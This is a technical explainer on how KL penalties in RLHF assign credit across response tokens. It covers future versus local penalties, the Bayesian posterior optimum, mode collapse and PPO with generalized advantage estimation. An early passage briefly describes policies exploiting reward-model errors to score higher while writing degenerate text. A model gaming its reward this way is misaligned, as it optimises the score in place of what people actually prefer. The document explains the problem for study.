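# How KL penalties in RLHF assign credit across the tokens of a response

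## What a KL penalty is and what the horizon of its credit means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce responses that people prefer. The model writes responses to a set of prompts, a second model trained on human judgements scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the first model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Most implementations also subtract a penalty for moving away from the model as it was before RLHF. This is called a KL penalty because the standard measure of that movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

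A language model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the KL penalty is the sum of one amount per token. Suppose a response starts to depart from the original model at its 200th token. Depending on how the training code applies the penalty, training can make only that token less likely, or it can also make the earlier tokens that led to it less likely. The difference is easy to miss because the total penalty on the response is the same in both cases.

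### The parts of the training setup

Let $x$ be a prompt. Given the prompt and whatever tokens already stand in the response, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Sampling one token, appending it and repeating until an end marker comes up gives a response $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

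Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$; together with the prompt they form the prefix. In reinforcement learning, a policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives each action a probability in each situation. Here the situation is the prefix and the action is the next token. The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is usually a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. During training it is used only to compute the probabilities it assigns to the tokens the policy sampled. The reward $r(x, y)$ is a single number that arrives once the response is complete. It comes from the reward model or, in mathematics and programming, often from a program that checks the answer.

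A reward model only approximates human judgement, and unrestrained optimization will exploit its errors. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a version of GPT-2 to continue passages of fiction in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and gave several reasons for their penalty. It acts as an entropy bonus, which keeps the policy's choices varied. It keeps the policy near text on which the reward model is still valid. In their style tasks, the penalty was also part of the task itself, because the human labelers judged style and the penalty had to maintain coherence and topic. When they used a sentiment classifier as the reward, policies that moved further from the reference model scored higher but wrote less natural text. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, says over-optimized models produce repeated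 text, switches of language, excessive special characters, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but ends in a badly wrong answer.

### From the log-ratio to the KL of a response

The basic quantity is the log-ratio of a sampled token:

$$\ell_t = \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

If the policy gives a token probability 0.6 and the reference model gives it 0.2, the log-ratio is $\log 3$, about 1.1. If the two probabilities are swapped, it is about −1.1. These values are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

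The KL divergence at a given prefix is the average log-ratio over next tokens, weighted by the policy's probabilities. This average is never negative, although individual log-ratios can be, and it is zero only when the two models give identical next-token probabilities. The divergence is large where the policy puts substantial probability on a token that is unlikely under the reference model. Because of the weighting, a token that is likely under the reference model but has almost no probability under the policy contributes little. Swapping the two models gives the forward KL, which behaves differently.

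For a whole response, the logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum, so the log-ratio of the response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. Averaging over responses from the policy gives the chain rule:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

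The first equality defines KL for whole responses. The second follows from holding each prefix fixed and averaging $\ell_t$ over the next token. The KL of a sequence is therefore the expected sum of its token-level KLs, which is the form Tang and Munos (2025) give in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*.

None of this is an approximation. The policy generates the prefixes inside the expectation, so it affects the sum both by setting the next-token probabilities at each prefix and by determining which prefixes occur. The horizon of credit depends on whether training takes the second effect into account.

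### The objective and the token weight

The usual objective is the expected reward minus the penalty:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big]$$

The parameters of the policy are $\theta$, and the coefficient $\beta$ is the amount of reward subtracted per nat. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward to have variance 1 on the reference model's samples and used $\beta = 0.1$ for summaries of news articles, so a summary whose log-ratios add up to 10 nats loses one standard deviation of reward. In practice, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, the score comes at the end of the response, while each token receives a penalty of roughly $\beta \ell_t$.

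The policy that maximizes this objective has a closed form, but training approaches it in small steps, and credit is a property of the steps. Each step follows the policy gradient, which has the shape

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

The gradient on the right is the direction in parameter space that makes token $y_t$ more probable given its prefix. The token weight $w_t$ raises the token's probability if it is positive and lowers it if it is negative, and its magnitude scales the update.

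For the reward alone, the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$ gives $w_t = r(x,y)$ for every token. The KL term takes more care, because the parameters appear inside the log-ratio as well as in the sampling. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) accordingly writes its gradient in two parts. One comes from differentiating the per-token estimates themselves, the other from the way a change in parameters alters which responses the policy samples. For the plain log-ratio the first part averages to zero, as Tang and Munos show, because the probabilities of all responses must always sum to one. Only the sampling part survives. It gives every token the weight

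$$w_t = r(x,y) - \beta \sum_{s=1}^{T} \ell_s$$

So far, then, each token pays for the whole response, including departures that happened before it.

### Why past costs drop out

Take a cost $\ell_s$ at a position $s$ earlier than $t$. Its contribution to the push on token $t$ is, on average,

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_s \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big]
&= \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\ell_s \, \mathbb{E}_{y_t}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big]\Big] \\
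&= \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\ell_s \, \nabla_\theta \sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})\Big] \\
&= \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\big[\ell_s \, \nabla_\theta 1\big] = 0
\end{aligned}$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. The first line works because $\ell_s$ is already a fixed number once the prefix is fixed. That step fails for the token's own cost, which depends on $y_t$ directly. It also fails for every later cost, because $y_t$ is then part of the prefix at which both models compute their probabilities. Those terms have to stay.

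Dropping the past terms leaves the average gradient unchanged and makes each estimate of it less noisy. OpenAI's *Extra Material*, a supplement to its Spinning Up course, proves this standard reinforcement learning result under the heading "Don't Let the Past Distract You". Tang and Munos note that it removes almost half of the terms. In *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, Jang (2026) withdrew an earlier remark that treating each token as a separate action raises the variance. Jang now writes that when rewards arrive token by token, counting only what lies ahead should lower it. When the only reward is a final pass or fail, this makes no difference, since that reward lies ahead of every token. It matters in practice for the KL penalty, which is one of the few quantities in language-model training that do arrive token by token.

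The same argument permits subtracting from the reward any baseline that does not depend on $y_t$, for instance the average reward of other responses to the same prompt. What is left is the advantage $A_t$, a measure of how much better a choice turned out than expected. The token weight becomes

$$w_t = A_t - \beta \sum_{s=t}^{T} \ell_s$$

### Future cost, local penalty and horizon of credit

The future cost is the sum in that last formula, which runs from the token itself to the end of the response. Some papers call it the KL return-to-go, after the reinforcement-learning term for the rewards still to come. A local penalty keeps only the first term of the sum, so the weight is $A_t - \beta \ell_t$ and the penalty on each token depends only on that token's log-ratio.

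In *EMA Policy Gradient*, Zhang and Ba (2026) compare the two gradients, which differ only in the range of the sum. Tang and Munos call the local version a partial gradient because it is the derivative of the token-level KLs with the prefixes held fixed. According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), it omits an early token's effect on the distribution of later prefixes and, through them, on the KL terms at later positions.

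Suppose a policy has learned to begin responses with enthusiastic words followed by strings of punctuation. One of its responses has four tokens with the log-ratios below. The advantage is 1 for every token and $\beta$ is 0.1.

| Token | Log-ratio | Future cost | Weight with future cost | Weight with local penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great | 0.1 | 4.0 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| question | 0.2 | 3.9 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
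| ! | 1.5 | 3.7 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| !!! | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The last token has the same weight under both rules, since nothing follows it. The opening word loses 0.40 of its weight under one rule and 0.01 under the other. The local penalty still pushes against the exclamation marks at their own positions, but it puts almost no pressure on the word that led to them.

A single response can overstate how much later KL penalties affect a token, because training averages over many responses. If responses that open with "Great" have the same later penalty, on average, as other responses, that penalty acts as another baseline and cancels. Later penalties change the average update to a token's probability only to the extent that choosing the token changes how far the policy then departs from the reference model.

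The horizon of credit is how many tokens ahead a consequence can be and still change a token's weight. It is zero for a local penalty and extends to the end of the response for the future cost. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 gives an intermediate case. It multiplies a cost $k$ tokens ahead by $\gamma^k$, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ a cost one hundred tokens later counts for about 37% of its size. According to Lambert, virtually all RLHF implementations set the factor to 1 because the reward scores the response as a whole. The reward and the penalty can have different horizons in the same training run, since a final reward affects every token's weight even when the penalty is strictly local.

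Researchers disagree about which version to use. Zhang and Ba accept that the future KL term matches the stated objective but still recommend the local penalty for long reasoning. Yao and colleagues restore the future term.

### A different limit: the step size in PPO

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind much early RLHF, contains a second, similar-looking restraint. PPO compares each token's probability under the current policy with its probability under the "old" policy, which generated the current batch of responses. It clips the ratio of the two to a narrow band around 1, for example 0.8 to 1.2. Once an update has moved a token past the edge of the band in the direction the advantage favours, the token gets no further push from that batch. Each new batch has its own old policy, whereas the reference model usually stays fixed for the entire run. Yao and colleagues use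 separate symbols for the two ratios, which is helpful because some descriptions call both comparison models the reference.

Clipping and the KL penalty can each restrain the policy without the other. PPO often takes only one gradient step per batch. The clipping then never acts, Lambert notes, because the current and old policies are identical. That leaves only the KL penalty to restrain the policy. In 2026 it has become common to do the reverse and drop the KL penalty, which leaves no KL credit to assign. Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* that the recipes for GLM-5 and for Kimi K2 through K3 have no KL penalty to a reference model, though both limit drift from the policy that did the sampling. In TMax, a recipe for terminal agents that Lambert co-wrote, a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the final version set $\beta$ to zero.

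### Why the horizon matters

The horizon limits how far ahead training can reward or penalize a choice for its consequences. If an early token makes a large departure likely three hundred tokens later, a penalty with a horizon of zero does not discourage the early token for that effect, but a penalty whose horizon reaches the departure does. The horizon describes the training signal, so its length does not show whether the trained model has long-range goals or plans ahead. The sum of log-ratios stops at the last token of the response or, if training scores several turns of tool use together, at the end of that episode. Anything the response brings about after that adds nothing to the sum.

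## Working out what the penalised objective asks for

Whether a short or a long horizon is right depends on which policy maximises the objective. For a reward with a KL penalty, that policy has an exact formula. Rewriting the formula as a probability for each token shows how strongly the probability of an early token should depend on what comes after it.

### The optimal policy

Take a single prompt and leave it out of the notation. The KL term is an expected log-ratio under the policy, so it fits inside the same expectation as the reward:

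$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The last denominator is a positive number for each response. These numbers do not add up to one, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing by their sum, $Z$, turns them into a distribution:

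$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Replacing the denominator by $Z\,\pi^*(y)$ gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term, $\beta \log Z$, does not depend on the policy, so maximizing the objective is the same as minimizing the KL divergence to $\pi^*$. The highest possible score is $\beta \log Z$, which only $\pi^*$ attains. The penalty in the objective instead measures the KL divergence to the reference model.

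The equivalence also holds for each exact gradient step, because $\beta \log Z$ does not depend on $\theta$. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) give the gradient as $\nabla_\theta J = -\beta\, \nabla_\theta \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*)$.

According to the formula, an extra $\beta$ of reward makes a response $e$ times more likely relative to the others. A response that the reference model never produces still has probability zero, however high its reward.

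### The optimum as a Bayesian posterior

Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of some evidence and normalizes the result. The formula for $\pi^*$ has the same form. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) takes the reference model as the prior and $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ as the likelihood. The evidence is an invented yes-or-no variable, "this response is optimal", which is true with probability $e^{r(y)/\beta}$. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, rewards must be zero or less. Any reward with an upper limit can meet this condition if that limit is subtracted from it, and dividing by $Z$ cancels the effect of the subtraction on $\pi^*$.

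On this reading, $\pi^*$ is the distribution of the reference model's responses, given that the response is optimal. Training fits a neural network to this posterior by variational inference, which means raising a lower bound on the log-probability of the evidence. In the notation above, the bound is $J/\beta \le \log Z$, and the gap is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$.

The idea is older than RLHF. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, gives each step of a decision process its own optimality variable and derives the best policy by conditioning on all of them. Levine starts from a uniform prior over actions, which leads to a reward for entropy, and notes that one can include any other prior in the reward. For a language model, the prior is the reference model's next-token distribution.

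When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\beta = 0.1$, the factor for a correct answer is $e^{10}$, about 22,026, and the factor for a wrong one is 1. The posterior is then very nearly the reference model's distribution over its own correct answers.

Without the penalty, the prior drops out of the objective, leaving $\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y)$. This sum rises whenever probability moves from a response to one with a higher reward, so the optimum puts all the probability on the highest-reward response, or splits it in any way among responses that tie for highest. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and attribute it to the objective. Even with perfect exploration and a reward that captured human preferences exactly, the optimum would still mean always producing the same sequence. They concede that in translation or summarization one may want only the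 single best output, but reply that a full distribution also measures the model's uncertainty and that the single most likely output is often poor.

From this they conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They argue that reward maximization without a divergence term degenerates, whereas methods that minimize a divergence without being reinforcement learning work about as well as KL-penalized training. That conclusion does not follow from the algebra, because by their own derivation the penalized objective is also an ordinary expected reward, with the log-ratio subtracted from $r$, and both descriptions have the same optimal policy. They also list regularities that the Bayesian view does not explain, such as reward growing roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence during RLHF.

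The Bayesian view does separate the target from the method of reaching it. Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Monte Carlo*, target the same posterior without training the language model. They run a fixed model on several attempts in parallel and use a small learned value function to discard weak attempts and copy strong ones. This beat prompting across three simulated agent environments. With enough computation at run time, it also beat models trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, use the same Bayesian reading in a safety argument. They count reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, alongside prompting, as a way to condition a model that predicts text, though they are unsure that this is the best account of RLHF.

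### From whole responses to single tokens

The posterior assigns probabilities to complete responses, but a language model needs next-token probabilities. To get them, add up the posterior over every response that begins with a given prefix. The reference probability of the prefix factors out, which leaves

$$\pi^*(y_{\le t}) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t})\, M(y_{\le t}), \qquad M(y_{\le t}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid y_{\le t})}\left[e^{r(y)/\beta}\right]$$

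$M$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ when the reference model writes the rest of the response. For a complete response $M$ is just $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, and for the empty prefix it is $Z$. Dividing the probability of one prefix by that of the prefix one token shorter gives the next-token rule:

$$\pi^*(y_t \mid y_{<t}) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})\, \frac{M(y_{\le t})}{M(y_{<t})}$$

*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) derives the same factorization, with the model that generated the training samples in the place of the reference model.

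Under the previous section's objective, the optimal policy thus multiplies each token's reference probability by an average over all possible continuations to the end of the response. The correct horizon is therefore the whole remaining response.

Taking logarithms makes the connection with KL credit explicit. Let $V(y_{\le t}) = \beta \log M(y_{\le t})$. This is the soft value of a prefix, measured in units of reward. It lies between the average reward of the reference model's continuations and the highest reward among them, because the exponential gives good continuations extra weight. The next-token rule becomes

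$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})} = V(y_{\le t}) - V(y_{<t})$$

At the optimum, $\beta$ times a token's log-ratio equals the change in soft value that the token causes. These changes telescope, so over a whole response they add up to $r(y) - \beta \log Z$, the response's reward minus a constant.

Soft value already includes the cost of later departures. Applying the derivation of $\pi^*$ to the rest of a response, with the prefix held constant, shows that

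$$V(y_{\le t}) = \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r(y) - \beta \sum_{s > t} \ell_s \,\Big|\, y_{\le t}\right]$$

This is the best expected reward available from the prefix, net of the KL penalty on every token still to come.

With a future cost, the update stops on average at the posterior, as it should. Before subtracting any baseline, the weight of token $y_t$ is $r(y) - \beta \sum_{s \ge t} \ell_s$. At the posterior, the penalty term $\beta \sum_{s \ge t} \ell_s$ telescopes to $r(y) - V(y_{<t})$, so the weight equals $V(y_{<t})$. This depends only on the tokens before $y_t$, so, like any baseline, it adds nothing to the update on average.

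### A two-token tree

A small example shows how much the later tokens can matter. The first token is A or B, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. One second token earns a reward of 1, and any other earns 0. The reference model picks the rewarded token with probability 0.01 after A and 0.5 after B. The KL penalty coefficient is 0.1.

After A, the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is $0.01 \times 22{,}026.5 + 0.99 = 221.25$. After B, it is $0.5 \times 22{,}026.5 + 0.5 = 11{,}013.7$. Since A and B have equal reference probabilities, their posterior probabilities are proportional to these two averages.

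| First token | Average of exp(reward/β) | Soft value | Posterior probability | Chance of the rewarded token next | KL of the second token (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 221.25 | 0.540 | 2.0% | 99.55% | 4.56 |
| B | 11,013.7 | 0.931 | 98.0% | 99.995% | 0.69 |

Under this policy the expected reward is 0.9999 and the KL divergence from the reference model is 1.37 nats. The objective comes to 0.863, which matches $\beta \log Z$.

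The two branches have almost the same expected reward, because the optimal policy gets the reward more than 99.5% of the time after either first token. Their KL penalties differ much more. After A, the policy has to raise the probability of the rewarded token from 1% to nearly 100%, which incurs a penalty of 4.56 nats, or 0.456 in units of reward. After B, the penalty is 0.069 in the same units. Subtracting these penalties from the expected rewards gives soft values of 0.540 for A and 0.931 for B. B's advantage therefore comes almost entirely from the KL penalty on the next token. A local penalty does not pass this difference back to the first token, so it would leave the probability of A at about 49%.

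Bayes' rule gives the same answer in fewer steps. The reference model succeeds through A with probability 0.005 and through B with probability 0.25, so given a success, the odds that it came through A are 1 to 50.

An example from distillation, which trains a student model to imitate one or more teachers, shows that following the objective to the end of the response is not always desirable. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li et al., 2026) considers a student that minimizes its weighted average KL divergence from several teachers, treating a reference model as one more teacher. The optimal student multiplies each token's score by a sum over continuations, much as the posterior does. In the paper's example, an expert with weight 0.9 picks the correct first token, a, with probability 0.99. After a, the expert is nearly deterministic, but after the wrong token, b, its predictions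 are uncertain at every step. The remaining weight of 0.1 belongs to a teacher that always predicts uniformly.

The sum over continuations is larger where the expert spreads its probability more evenly, and the difference compounds with length. With these numbers, the optimal student picks token a 98% of the time in a one-token response and about 85% of the time in a forty-token response. From 68 tokens on, it picks b more often, even though it still ranks complete responses in the same order as the expert. This behaviour is optimal for the sequence-level objective. A shorter horizon would depart from that objective but might still produce the better first token.

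### Log-ratios as token-level credit

If a log-ratio at the optimum is a change in soft value, a trained model already contains a judgement about each of its tokens. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, apply this to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. The original derivation of DPO treats a whole response as a single choice. Rafailov and colleagues redo it token by token and arrive at the relation above, with a term for any reward a token earns directly:

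$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})} = r_t + V(y_{\le t}) - V(y_{<t})$$

The value after the last token is set to zero, so the final score enters through $r_t$. Adding the change in value from one token to the next to a reward does not change the optimal policy, by an older theorem of reinforcement learning. The scaled log-ratios are therefore a legitimate way to spread one final score over the tokens of a response.

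To see whether a real model does this, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. They then took a correct summary of a post about a job interview and introduced two errors, a salary offer of 250k instead of 38k and a management position instead of an entry-level one. The log-ratios changed mainly at the false tokens, although the model had been trained only on comparisons between whole summaries. They acknowledge that this evidence is qualitative.

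Reading credit off a model in this way requires the model to be optimal for the intended reward. Every policy is optimal for some reward, because if a response's reward is defined as $\beta$ times its log-ratio, the formula for $\pi^*$ returns that policy. A badly trained model's log-ratios are therefore exact changes in soft value for a reward that nobody chose. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) gives a related warning about using a model's likelihoods as token credit. A model that scores text need not be optimal for the task's reward, and a single reward at the end of a response can be divided among the tokens in more than one way.

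*VIMPO* (2026) derives values from the policy through the optimality condition, instead of training a critic (a second model that predicts the remaining return). It uses the ordinary expected return, not the soft value. One stated reason is that the advantage then requires no estimate of future KL penalties.

### When the posterior describes training

The posterior is the place where exact optimization of the full objective ends. A training run reaches it only under several conditions.

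For credit assignment, it matters most that the update follows the gradient of the whole objective. In the tree, a penalty that includes later tokens gives A and B the same average weight at the posterior, 0.863, so the update doesn't shift probability between them. With a local penalty, the average weights there would be 1.32 for A and 0.93 for B, and training would move away from the posterior towards A.

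Discounting also changes the target. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) notes that the per-step penalties add up to a KL divergence over the full trajectory when the discount factor is 1. Levine describes a factor $\gamma$ below 1 as a chance of $1-\gamma$ at every step that the process ends with no further reward. In the tree, applying a factor of 0.9 to both reward and penalty raises the probability of A from 2.0% to 2.9%. The effect can be much larger in long responses, where the discount compounds.

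The probabilities must also refer to complete responses, including the end marker. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) states that expected token KLs add up to the sequence KL provided both use the same distribution over finished sequences and the same next-token probabilities. A discount that depends on response length requires a more complex model.

When a language model writes text, the next prefix is the old one plus the chosen token, and Levine shows that the Bayesian derivation is exact in such deterministic settings. With tool use, the model doesn't control what a web search or a program run returns. Conditioning on success would then also condition on lucky results, and the policy would take risks as though it could count on them. Levine corrects this by holding the environment's probabilities constant and letting only the policy change.

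The formula doesn't describe how training proceeds. A real run estimates its gradient from a limited number of samples, adjusts parameters that all tokens share, and usually stops before it converges. The network may also be unable to represent the posterior exactly. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses how the relative probability of two outcomes changes during training. In its analysis, the expected-reward term pushes the policy to concentrate on few outcomes and the KL penalty only counteracts this, so the result depends on careful tuning.

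### Equal rewards and the collapse onto few answers

Korbak and colleagues credit the KL penalty with preserving the variety of the original model. GX-Chen and colleagues start from the same optimum and come to a much less reassuring view. Dividing the posterior probabilities of two responses cancels $Z$ and leaves

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

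If the rewards are equal, the last term vanishes and the two responses keep the odds they had under the reference model, whatever the coefficient. This is usually the case in mathematics and programming, where every correct answer scores 1. A correct solution that the reference model produces fifty times less often than another stays fifty times rarer, like the route through A in the tree. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* reaches a similar result for agents. When many texts trigger the same action and earn the same return, the optimal policy keeps the reference model's distribution among those texts.

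If the rewards differ, a small coefficient can turn a small gap into a very large difference in probability. With $\beta = 0.001$, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, and two responses to which the reference model gives equal probability, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-reward response more than $10^{43}$ times as probable. They conclude that loss of diversity is often the correct solution of the objective, so a better optimizer would only reach it more reliably. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), the version they published at ICLR, claims a little more cautiously that under common settings the target distribution tends to concentrate on a single high-reward region, and that this holds for the forward KL as well.

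*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference model gives every action some probability, so does the KL-penalized optimum, which therefore cannot collapse to a single action. This is compatible with the previous result, although it appears to contradict it. A response with a relative probability of $10^{-43}$ still has nonzero probability, but no one will ever sample it, and GX-Chen and colleagues count a distribution as diverse only if all high-reward responses have high probability.

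Their simplest experiment fits the theory only partly. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to output a random integer that is either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. All but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which the original model already preferred. Because the rewards were equal, the posterior would have kept the original odds between the two numbers. Runs that stopped producing one of the numbers therefore lost more diversity than the objective required, and any that settled on 2 also reversed the original preference. The experiment is good evidence that training loses diversity, but it does not show that the optimum accounts for all of the loss.

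Their remedy changes the reward. Among the responses above some threshold of quality, they choose as an anchor, $z$, the one that the reference model finds most likely. Every response $y$ above the threshold then receives

$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The added term cancels the reference probability in the formula for $\pi^*$, so all good responses become equally likely at the optimum. In the task with two numbers, many runs with this reward produced 1 and 2 about equally often. On open-ended chat questions, the gains over two standard algorithms were smaller. With the ordinary KL penalty, responses trained with this reward averaged 4.14 distinct answers, compared with 3.96 and 3.88 for the standard algorithms, and the error ranges overlap.

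All of this is consistent with the derivation of the posterior, which GX-Chen and colleagues use throughout, but it shows that a Bayesian update need not preserve variety. A small coefficient amounts to very strong evidence, which overwhelms the prior. Equal rewards amount to evidence that favours neither answer, so the prior's preferences survive, including unwanted ones. The modified reward increases diversity but loses the Bayesian interpretation, because its likelihood contains the reference probability of the response, whereas in ordinary conditioning the evidence does not depend on how probable the response was beforehand.

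## Adding the penalty to the reward, as in PPO

The early RLHF systems for language models subtracted the KL penalty from the reward and gave the result to PPO, so a departure from the reference model counts as lost reward. If PPO credits a token with all the reward that comes after it, that credit also includes all the later penalties, as the objective requires. In practice, PPO rarely just adds up everything that follows. It uses a discount, a second factor called lambda, and a critic, and all three affect how far back in the response a penalty changes the credit that tokens receive.

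### From Ziegler and colleagues to InstructGPT

Ziegler and colleagues adopted the penalty from work by Jaques and colleagues on generating music and dialogue. They subtracted $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the whole response from its score. They kept $\beta$ constant in some runs and adjusted it in others to hold the divergence near a target.

PPO treats each token as an action and needs a reward for each one. Since the log-ratio of a response is the sum of its token log-ratios, the penalty splits up exactly:

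$$r_t = \begin{cases} -\beta\, \ell_t & \text{if } t < T \\ r(x,y) - \beta\, \ell_T & \text{if } t = T \end{cases}$$

One round of training then has four steps:

1. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores each finished response.
2. The policy and the reference model both compute the log-probability of every sampled token. Subtracting one from the other gives the log-ratios.
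3. The training code multiplies each log-ratio by $-\beta$ to get the token's reward, and adds the reward model's score at the last token.
4. PPO converts these rewards into token weights and updates the policy.

The last step treats the log-ratios as constants, so no gradient flows through them. This doesn't change the average gradient, because the gradient of the log-ratio averages to zero. The log-ratios become slightly out of date, since the code computes them once per batch, from the policy that generated the responses, and PPO may then make several updates. The code also pads shorter responses, and both models can assign log-probabilities to the padding. Lambert's example code sets the rewards there to zero, because they would otherwise be included in the sum of future penalties for the real tokens.

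In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used this procedure to train models that summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. They set $\beta$ to 0.05, the discount to 1 and lambda to 0.95, and went through each batch four times. Their critic was a separate network that started as a copy of the reward model.

InstructGPT extended the method from summaries to general instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used a version of GPT-3 that they had fine-tuned on human demonstrations as the reference model. They applied the penalty at each token, with a $\beta$ of 0.02 and no discount, and allowed responses of up to about 1,000 tokens. Their appendix on RLHF training does not list lambda, but it refers to Stiennon and colleagues for the KL part of the reward. They nevertheless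 call the training environment a bandit, which is a problem with one action and one reward. The bandit and per-token descriptions give a response the same total reward, but they can lead to different token weights.

### Generalized advantage estimation

The simplest token weight is the sum of all rewards from the token to the end of the response. It is correct on average but noisy, because it includes the results of many later choices that have little to do with the token. In *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) proposed using a critic to reduce this noise. They developed the method for simulated robots that learn to walk, and PPO for language models also uses it.

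The critic, $\hat V$, predicts how much reward is still to come after a given prefix. Because the penalty is part of the reward, the prediction is net of future KL penalties. Comparing the predictions before and after a token shows how far the token changed the outlook:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma \hat V(y_{\le t}) - \hat V(y_{<t})$$

The usual name for $\delta_t$ is the temporal-difference error, but "surprise" is a fair description. It is positive when things turned out better than the critic expected. After the last token $\hat V$ is zero. The token weight adds up the surprises from the token onwards and shrinks the later ones:

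$$w_t = \sum_{k=0}^{T-t} (\gamma\lambda)^k\, \delta_{t+k}$$

This complete token weight includes both the reward and the KL penalty, so the update needs no separate penalty term. Many implementations then standardize the weights by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework that simulates human feedback, does this over a whole batch because standardizing within small minibatches made training unstable. The division scales the reward and KL parts equally, so it doesn't change the horizon.

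The discount $\gamma$ and the factor $\lambda$ both multiply later surprises. A discount below 1 also changes the critic's prediction target, so distant penalties count for less even if the critic is perfect. Lambda leaves that target unchanged and only sets how much the weight relies on observed rewards versus the critic. Schulman and colleagues show that a lambda below 1 biases the gradient only if the critic is inaccurate, whereas a discount below 1 biases it regardless.

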